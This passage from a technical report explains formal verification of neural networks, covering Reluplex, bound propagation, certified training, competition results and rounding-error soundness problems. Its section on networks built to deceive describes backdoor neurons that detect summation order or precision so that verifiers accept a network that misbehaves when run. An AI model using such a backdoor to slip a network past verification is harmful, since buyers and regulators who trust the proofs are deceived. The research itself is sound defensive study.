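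This search finished without splitting into cases. Searches often cannot, because repairing one rule keeps breaking another. After five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem in two. In one case it assumes b ≥ 0, so a = b, and in the other it assumes b ≤ 0, so a = 0. Either assumption replaces the ReLU rule with a linear one. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the specification holds.

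In the worst case, Reluplex would have to split on every neuron and check every combination. Two techniques usually prevent this. First, Reluplex keeps deriving tighter limits on the variables. If these show that a neuron's b can never be negative, the neuron must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. Second, Reluplex traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once.

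Katz and colleagues proved that the procedure is sound and complete, but their proof assumes exact arithmetic. The program rounds its numbers for speed, and they acknowledged that the program's soundness was therefore not guaranteed.

### The test on ACAS Xu

The test case was ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision avoidance system that Platzer had studied. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft electronics. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

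Each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

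Developers had tested an earlier system of this kind in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties, each covering a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds. The third is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. Its formal version covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks it applied to, in about 11 minutes each.

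| Property | Outcome, by number of networks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 |
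| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 28 |
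| 10. Intruder far away, different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 |

The hours for the first property cover only the 41 proofs. In total, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 combinations of network and property. For the third property it needed about 1,240 splits per network, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. On eight simpler questions, the best general-purpose solver answered three with a limit of four hours per question, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

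For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers intended to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2, however, turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The fault was in the specification, a problem that the 2015 priorities classed under validity.

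All ten properties concern the advice a network gives at a single moment. Whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other depends on the closed loop, meaning the controller and the aircraft it steers over time. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, the property that no change smaller than a stated size δ to a given input alters the network's answer. For an image, δ limits the change to each pixel, so engineers can write this specification without defining what the image shows. They tested five inputs to one ACAS Xu network. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1. A larger region around the input leaves more neurons undecided, so the difficulty of a proof depends on the size of the region as well as the size of the network. Proving robustness at all inputs at once was harder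 still because it requires comparing two copies of the network, and they could do it only for small networks.

### Bounds instead of cases

Reluplex proves a specification by searching exhaustively for a counterexample and finding none. Most leading verifiers now begin instead with bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute ranges guaranteed to contain the network's values. If every output in the final range satisfies the specification, the specification is proved.

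Intervals are the simplest bounds, but they can't prove the specification f ≤ 0.6 for the same function f. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. These intervals show only that f is at most 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the specification. The bound is correct but loose because it combines the largest value of the first neuron, which occurs only at x = 1, with the smallest value of the second, which occurs only when x is at most 0.5.

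A linear relaxation wastes less because it remembers how each neuron depends on its input. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used such an approximation of the whole network to guide a search through cases. If a neuron's input b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then its output a satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ b and a ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

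On a graph, these three inequalities enclose a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. The triangle contains some points the neuron can never produce, but its edges are straight, so a linear program can handle it.

For the first neuron of f, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper edge gives a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, the lower edges give a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Therefore

f = a₁ − 2a₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5).

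The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75, which is better than 1 but still above 0.6. Part of the remaining slack comes from drawing a separate triangle for each neuron. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that this ignores dependencies between neurons in the same layer. A shape enclosing both neurons together could give the exact maximum of 0.5, but such shapes are more complicated to compute.

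Solving a linear program for every bound is slow in large networks. Verifiers in the CROWN family instead choose one lower line and one upper line for each neuron and carry these through the layers. For the second neuron of f, the line a₂ ≥ α(x − 0.5) is valid for any α between 0 and 1, but the bound on f depends on which α is chosen. The bound is 1 with α = 0 and 3 with α = 1. With α = 0.25 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75, as good as the linear program's. A computer can find good values of α with the same gradient methods and graphics processors it uses for training.

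### Splitting when the bounds are too loose

When the bounds don't settle a question, branch and bound splits it into smaller ones. The natural place to split f is x = 0, where the first neuron switches on.

- If x is at most 0, both neurons are inactive and f = 0.
- If x is at least 0, the first neuron is active, so a₁ = x exactly. The second keeps its triangle, and f ≤ x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which is at most 0.5.

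Both bounds are below 0.6, so the specification holds for the whole range. The verifier proved this without splitting the second neuron. In a large network, most of the saved computation comes from neurons that it never has to split.

Better bounds leave fewer cases to check. A program that used only intervals, and halved the range of x wherever they failed, would need six pieces to prove the same fact. But each piece would take less work, so designers have to balance the work a bound takes against the number of splits it avoids.

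*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that Reluplex and several other verifiers are special cases of branch and bound. The verifiers differ in how they compute bounds and in what they split. Some split the range of an input, which works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but badly for an image with thousands of pixels, because halving the range of one pixel barely improves the bounds. The paper therefore introduced a way to pick a promising neuron to split that requires little computation, and it succeeded on image networks where earlier methods often failed.

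Fast bound propagation could not take full account of the assumptions that splits introduce, such as "this neuron is active", so verifiers went back to solving linear programs for each case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) showed how to include these assumptions as additional adjustable numbers, alongside the slopes of the lines. This method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. It is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

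### Complete and incomplete methods

Bound propagation without splitting is sound but incomplete. When it fails to prove a true specification, as it did with f ≤ 0.6, the verifier has to return "unknown".

Adding branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case the verifier splits every neuron, and each remaining case is a linear program that either yields a counterexample or rules one out. If the specification had been f ≤ 0.45, for example, the case x ≥ 0 would have yielded the counterexample x = 0.5, where f is 0.5.

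In practice, complete and incomplete methods differ less than their definitions suggest. A complete method is guaranteed to reach an answer eventually, but that may take longer than users can wait. Reluplex, for example, is complete but timed out on property 7. Wang and colleagues point out that stopping their complete method early turns it into a good incomplete one.

The guarantee of a finite number of cases also depends on the ReLU being made of straight pieces. Smooth functions such as the logistic curve have none, so splitting can keep improving the bounds without ever making them exact. Verifiers still enclose such functions between straight lines. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) does this by approximating the curve with short straight segments, shifting them until they lie entirely above or below it, and deriving the lines from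 the shifted segments. This is similar to the boxes used in 2010 but fits the curve much more tightly.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

How hard a proof is depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes. Consider

g(x) = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)).

For every x from −1 to 1, g(x) equals f(x), but plain interval bounds prove g(x) ≤ 0.5 in a single pass, without any relaxation or splitting. Both inner ReLUs output at least 0, so the outer ReLU receives at most 0.5.

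Ordinary training does not favour g over f, because both give the same answer on every example. Pulina and Tacchella tried to influence the outcome by adding training data. Whenever the boxes produced a false alarm, their program added the suspicious input to the training set, labelled with the network's own answer, and retrained the network. The limit they could prove fell from 0.575 to 0.45 metres, but retraining sometimes made a previously provable limit unprovable.

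In certified training, the program uses bound propagation to compute, for each training example, a guaranteed upper limit on the loss anywhere within a distance δ of that example. It then adjusts the weights to lower this limit, whereas ordinary training lowers only the loss at the example itself. Propagating bounds takes only additions, multiplications and maxima, so the program can compute gradients through it in the usual way. The limit can fall because the network becomes more robust or because its bounds become tighter, and both changes make the network easier to verify.

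A related method rewards neurons whose inputs stay on one side of zero throughout the neighbourhood of an example. Such a neuron is always active or always inactive there, so the verifier doesn't have to split it into two cases.

The proof does not depend on trusting the training, because the verifier still checks the finished network and produces no proof if training has failed to make the property provable. Certified training usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs, because the weights that fit the examples best often have loose bounds. The designer also has to choose the property and the size of δ before training starts, and weights that make one property easy to prove may help little with another.

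## How large a network can be verified, and for which properties?

In 2017, Reluplex could verify networks with 300 neurons. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is the best record of what verifiers have managed since then. Its largest network has 138 million parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts), yet the leading verifiers still fail on many questions about networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

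### The competition from 2020 to 2026

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the first edition as a friendly event with no winner. Eight teams ran their verifiers on their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so their results weren't fairly comparable. Since 2021, the organisers have run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost.

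Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and their time limits normally add up to no more than six hours, which allows, for example, six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes each.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether that is a proof or a counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time. The penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points in 2021 and is 150 today. The fastest tools used to receive a bonus, but the organisers had dropped it by 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100 for it, and the others get scores in proportion to their points. Because scores are relative, a tool can get 100 on a benchmark while leaving many of its instances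 unsolved.

The largest network had 855,600 parameters in 2020, 42 million in 2021 and 138 million in 2022. The 2022 network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, is still the largest that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026.

The winning methods changed quickly at first. All the teams in 2020 used ordinary processors, but by 2022 the top three all used graphics processors and branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won on its first appearance in 2021 and again in 2026. The runners-up have varied more. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and Vibecheck, a newcomer written with an AI coding assistant, came second in 2026.

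These results are an imperfect measure of progress. Brix and colleagues point out that both the tools and the benchmarks change every year, and that developers tune their tools to the benchmarks. Performance can depend heavily on the settings, so someone who applies the same verifier to a new problem may get considerably worse results.

### What the verifiers solved in 2026

The main part of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, and scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400. Vibecheck solved 3,108, and PyRAT, in third place, solved 2,679.

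A verifier solves an instance by either proving the specification or finding a counterexample, so "solved" does not mean "safe". α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 specifications and found counterexamples to 1,182. On a traffic-sign recognition benchmark, it solved 36 of 45 instances, all by finding counterexamples.

Many of the instances were also fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs a standard search for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%.

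The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks.

| Subject of the specification | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of simple controllers in every state | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Artificial "two-level lattice" networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
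| Predicted settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small pictures in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small pictures, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The improvement is clearest on ACAS Xu. The benchmark uses the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for Reluplex. It checks the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Each instance now has a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Some of this gain comes from faster hardware and from years of tuning on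 a familiar problem.

α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 instances in total, and 207 of these concern networks that classify, search or generate images. Nearly all of them let hundreds or thousands of input values vary at once.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, because branch and bound splits on neurons, and a layer's neuron count has little to do with its parameter count. In VGGNet16, for example, the first layer passes the same small filters over the whole picture, so it has about 3.2 million neurons but only 1,792 parameters. A later layer connects each of its 4,096 neurons to 25,088 inputs, which takes about 103 million parameters, three quarters of the network's total.

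The number of neurons matters less than how many of them the verifier has to split, and few need splitting when only small changes to the input are allowed. The VGGNet16 benchmark has 18 instances, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. They range from changes to one pixel to changes across the whole picture, but Ladner and colleagues do not state how much each pixel value may change. The 18 proofs show that verifiers can process a network of this size, but they are not evidence that it withstands the larger changes that people test on smaller networks.

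The number of inputs matters too. The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but most are zeros and only two inputs vary. Splitting the range of an input therefore works well, as it does for ACAS Xu, and several tools solved all 32 instances.

Small networks can also be hard to verify. In another benchmark, the networks have seven layers of 250 neurons, or 1,750 neurons in total, and α,β-CROWN left 28 of 180 instances unsolved, although the time limit was only about 30 seconds per instance. Brix and colleagues had already listed small networks among the field's open problems, because a small network can require an extremely precise analysis if its training did little to constrain its weights.

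Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program ReluSplitter uses this to make old benchmarks harder. It rewrites each network so that more neurons can switch on and off within the permitted range of inputs, while the network still computes the same function.

The size of network that verifiers can handle depends on the range of inputs and on how the network was trained, so a size limit means very little without those details.

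### How much robustness can be proved

Certified accuracy is a more informative measure. It is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report it for six image classifiers produced by recent certified training. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per network.

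CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger pictures in 200 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a permitted change of 2/255 means each value can rise or fall by up to 2.

| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
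| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first row, the network classified 8,354 of 10,000 pictures correctly. The verifier proved 6,604 of these robust and ran out of time on 658. For each of the remaining 1,090 or so, some change of at most 2 steps per value makes the network give a wrong answer.

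The wide network in the second row has a lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but the verifier is too slow to show whether it is less robust. If the wide network were robust on every picture that timed out, its figure would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network.

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out after 1,000 seconds each, for a total of about 35 days of computing without an answer. Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, considers this a major bottleneck, since better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

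The loss of ordinary accuracy is a more serious obstacle to practical use. Networks trained only for accuracy commonly classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The network built to withstand changes of 8 steps classifies 57% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and few engineers would accept that in exchange for a proof. Brix and colleagues called the loss severe in 2023, and the problem remains in the 2026 figures.

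### Transformers and language models

Today's language models are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention. Attention computes a weight for each part of the input and multiplies other computed values by these weights. Both factors depend on the input, which creates a difficulty that ReLU networks don't have.

Suppose a weight equals x and the value it multiplies equals 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1. Their product is at most 0.25. Interval bounds treat the two factors as independent, so they allow both to equal 1 and give an upper limit of 1. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 lowers the limit to 0.5, and more splits lower it further, but as with the logistic curve, the bound never becomes exact.

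The transformers in the 2026 competition are correspondingly small. The two vision transformers in the table have two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed them and replaced one standard component with another to make verification easier. The models classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The property to be verified is local robustness, meaning that a picture's classification must stay the same when each colour value changes by at most one step.

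The team removed the pictures that were easy to prove and those with counterexamples that a standard attack could find. α,β-CROWN then proved 123 of the remaining 200 within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200. But the team had removed most of the cases where the property is false, so this benchmark can hardly show whether a verifier wrongly answers "proved".

Some of the competition's image generators also contain transformers and have up to 68 million parameters. But only five of their inputs vary, so they are more like the lattice networks than the picture classifiers.

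One benchmark, safeNLP, deals with language, but the verifier examines only a network of about 4,000 parameters, not a language model. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, first converts each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The small network then sorts the embeddings into two classes. One version of the network recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions to which a chatbot might give harmful answers.

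The proposers generated variations of each sentence by changing letters, replacing words and having a language model rephrase it. They then took the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the variations. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

The proof covers only embeddings inside the box, and a new rephrasing may have an embedding outside it. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The guarantee carries over to users only if Sentence-BERT maps everything they might reasonably type into the boxes, so Sentence-BERT is part of the environmental assumption.

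Verification of generative language models is at an earlier stage. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by the NeuralSAT team whose subtitle describes it as a step towards an "abstract domain" for verifying large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that enclose a network's possible values, as intervals do for simple networks.

Developers seldom publish the sizes of the leading language models, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. That is more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16 and about two million times as many as the vision transformers. Parameter counts are a crude measure of difficulty, but the other factors also make language models harder to verify: they are transformers, their developers did not train them for easy verification, and a useful guarantee would have to cover an enormous variety of prompts.

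Two verifiers from Vanderbilt University can switch from proof to a statistical method that works better on large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees. Such guarantees would satisfy only the looser definition of verification in the 2015 priorities.

### What local robustness leaves out

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each can move up to 2 steps either way, it has five possible settings, and a single proof covers 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, variations of the picture.

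But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of that size, and almost none of them are close to a picture in the test set. The next photograph a camera takes will lie outside every neighbourhood that already has a proof. Running the verifier on the new photograph would show only that small changes don't alter the network's answer, not that the answer is right, because nobody has labelled the photograph yet.

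For new pictures, a certified accuracy of 66% is a statistical estimate. With 10,000 test pictures, it should be accurate to within about one percentage point, as long as the new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures. The same condition limited the statistical guarantees of 2015.

Small changes to colour values are also a poor model of how camera images change. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same to a person but can change many values by far more than 8 steps. The MetaRoom benchmark instead specifies movements of the camera. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances, 93 of them with proofs, but the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than those of a robot's camera in normal use.

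### Specifications that people can write

Verifiers have gone furthest beyond local robustness where the inputs and outputs are physical quantities with known meanings. In some benchmarks, the verifier checks whether a network's predictions for a power grid stay within the limits of the equipment, or whether its estimate of an aircraft component's remaining life falls in an expected range. For simple control tasks, the specification covers every state the system can be in, not just the neighbourhoods of a few examples. This is possible because two to six numbers describe the whole state.

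The new 2026 file format can express properties that compare several networks or several runs of one network, which the old format could not. One such property is monotonicity, which requires that the output not fall when a certain input rises. Five tools took part in a new benchmark on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, and four of them refuted all 50 specifications.

When nobody can write the desired property directly, designers sometimes use another network to define it. The image generators in the competition, for example, should produce a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the benchmark uses a second network to estimate the distance from the picture. A proof then shows that the estimate is within a margin of the requested distance. If the second network misjudges certain pictures, the generator can satisfy the specification and still draw the vehicle at the wrong distance.

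Even with a verifier fast enough to handle any network, proving a language model harmless would require a formula that is true of harmless replies and false of harmful ones. Whether a reply does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and neither appears in the network's inputs or outputs. Someone could use a classifier that labels replies as harmful instead, but the proof would then show only that the model never produces a reply the classifier rejects. The model could still produce harmful replies that the classifier misses.

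Honesty is at least as hard to specify. A false statement may be an honest mistake, so the specification could not just compare replies with the facts, even if someone could write all the facts down. It would have to compare what the model states with what the model takes to be true, and nobody has defined what a model takes to be true in terms of weights and neuron values that a verifier could use. The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to the subject. Its proposers mention European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. But the classifier only detects that a user has asked whether the chatbot is human, and the specification does not constrain the chatbot's reply.

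Some specifications for language models are easy to write but hard to verify because of scale, for example that the model never outputs a particular password. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 fragments, and a verifier would need tight bounds on a very large transformer for all of them together. Faster verifiers and networks that are easier to verify might eventually make such a proof possible. They would not help prove that a model is "honest" or "harmless", because those properties lack a formal specification.

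## Can a verifier declare a property proved when it is false?

A verifier can declare a false property proved for two reasons. Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the program that is eventually run rounds its numbers at every step. Verifiers also have bugs, like other programs. Either problem can produce a false "proved" that looks the same to the user as a true one.

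### How rounding changes a network

Computers often run neural networks in single-precision floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number. Beyond 2²⁴ (16,777,216), this format has no room for odd integers. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 therefore rounds back to 2²⁴, and the order of a calculation starts to matter:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

With real numbers, both equal 1. A neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs, and the order of addition depends on the software library, the processor and how many inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from one run to the next. A single set of weights therefore corresponds to many slightly different programs.

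Rounding can also break a property when no large numbers are involved. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use between layers. It computes x/(|x| + 1), which in real arithmetic never falls as x rises. In single precision, x = 15 gives 15/16 = 0.9375. For a slightly larger x, about 15.0000029, the denominator should be 16.0000029 but rounds to 16.0000038, so the result drops to about 0.93749994. A verifier that reasons about real numbers can therefore prove that SoftSign never falls, even though the program's output does.

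Each rounding error is usually less than one part in ten million. These errors matter mainly when two of the network's scores are almost tied or when someone has designed the network to magnify them.

### Searching for false claims of robustness

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for near-ties. They targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a question about a network into linear constraints with some whole-number variables and passes these to a commercial solver. They trained two small image classifiers to be robust, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. Each had two convolutional layers (which pass small filters over the picture) and two ordinary layers.

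For each classifier, they took 32 pictures that MIPVerify had declared robust. They darkened each picture, aiming to stop within a ten-millionth of the point where MIPVerify would no longer accept it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted variation that came closest to a wrong answer. Finally, they made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that variation's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the running program misclassified it. They repeated this for five ways of computing the convolutional layers in the PyTorch library.

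This gave 320 cases, and in 82 of them the search found a misclassified picture inside a neighbourhood that MIPVerify had declared safe. One fast method of computing convolutions, which had the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Ordinary claims of robustness are presumably false much less often, because this search deliberately targeted the edge of what the verifier accepts.

Incomplete verifiers have some accidental protection, because their loose bounds act as a safety margin. CROWN, which uses bound propagation, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still made it give a false proof by building a network for the purpose. They gave one neuron the largest constant that, in exact arithmetic, would keep it inactive for every permitted input. Any upward rounding error then switches the neuron on and changes the network's answer.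 CROWN declared the network robust, but the search found misclassified inputs for all five implementations.

### Networks built to deceive

A network from an untrusted supplier is therefore a harder case than one that engineers trained themselves. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network that exploits numerical errors in the verifier's solver. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tried this attack on several verifiers. It misled MIPVerify and two others that rely on such solvers, but not those that use only bound propagation.

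Their own attack works on both kinds, because it exploits the difference between the ideal network and the running program. They add a neuron that detects where the network is running. In one version, the neuron computes

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴,

with 512 ones. From left to right, the ones add up to 512, and the last two terms cancel. If the program starts with 2²⁴, each 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0. A result of 0 activates a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that makes it give wrong answers. Another version detects whether the program uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

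Szász and colleagues added these neurons to a digit classifier that was normally 98.11% accurate. When the backdoor was active, accuracy fell to 0.11%. One of the networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate when it classified ten pictures at a time but 0.11% accurate when it classified one at a time. The researchers then ran eight verifiers on the networks, one of them in three configurations, using 100 test pictures.

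| What the backdoor detects | Test environments that activated it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the numbers | the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, the version with 512 ones | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In most of the missed cases, the property that the verifier declared proved did hold for the ideal network. Szász and colleagues argue that the ideal network is the wrong thing to verify, because nobody runs it. The strongest version of their attack is also the least practical, because none of the eight environments they tried added the numbers in the order that activates it. The attack matters to a buyer or regulator who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's network. It is no reason to distrust a proof about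 one's own network, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the kind of neuron it relies on.

### Bugs in the verifiers

Arithmetic aside, it is hard to tell whether a verifier is reliable, because on difficult questions nobody knows the right answer. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be valid or the other tools may have missed a counterexample. The same problem affects the VNN-COMP competition. When tools disagree, any tool that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If none does, a false "proved" result earns 10 points, the same as a true one.

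Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition address this using questions whose answers their designers already know. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logical puzzles of the kind that Katz and colleagues used to show that verification is hard. Half of them have a solution. Each puzzle becomes a network with one input per variable and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 when all the clauses hold. The second becomes positive if any input is not 0 or 1, which rules out the false solutions with inputs of one half that were a flaw in the original argument. A counterexample exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

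Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entrant, solved 65 and made 14 errors, its only errors in the main part of the competition.

The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, which uses networks closer to ordinary ones. They built counterexamples into some of its 60 instances and made them hard to find by the standard method of following the network's gradients. The benchmark should therefore expose a verifier that answers "proved" just because its search for a counterexample failed. PyRAT proved 14 instances, found 7 counterexamples and left the other 39 undecided, as a sound verifier should when it can't find an answer. NeuralSAT solved 27 and made 8 errors. The team's own verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 59 and made one error.

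Ladner and colleagues report the following totals for the main part of the competition. The five tools missing from the table had no recorded errors.

| Tool | Instances solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
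| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The last column counts both false "proved" results, which are dangerous, and correctly detected violations whose counterexamples were written incorrectly, which are only clerical mistakes. Agate's 955 errors seem to be almost all of the second kind. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples. The results support this explanation, since Agate received credit for no counterexamples, and its 661 penalties on the sentence-classification benchmark almost match the 662 specifications that are false.

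NeuralSAT incurred 86 of its 94 penalties on the same benchmark. Those 86 and its 573 accepted counterexamples add up to 659, again just under 662, so invalid counterexamples are a plausible explanation here too. But the totals can't rule out false proofs.

A low penalty count does not prove that a verifier is sound either. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports "proved" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", because a violation could lie outside that range. The competition still accepted 204 of them as correct proofs, and SobolBox incurred only two penalties. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances but did not take part in SoundnessBench, where any tendency to report false proofs would have been easier to detect.

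### Penalties and tolerance

An entrant loses 150 points for each recorded error, as many as it earns for 15 correct answers. NeuralSAT finished fourth and would have been third without its penalties. An entrant still gains on average by answering whenever the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16. That threshold may be strict enough for a competition, but few engineers would accept a 6% chance of error in a proof about an aircraft.

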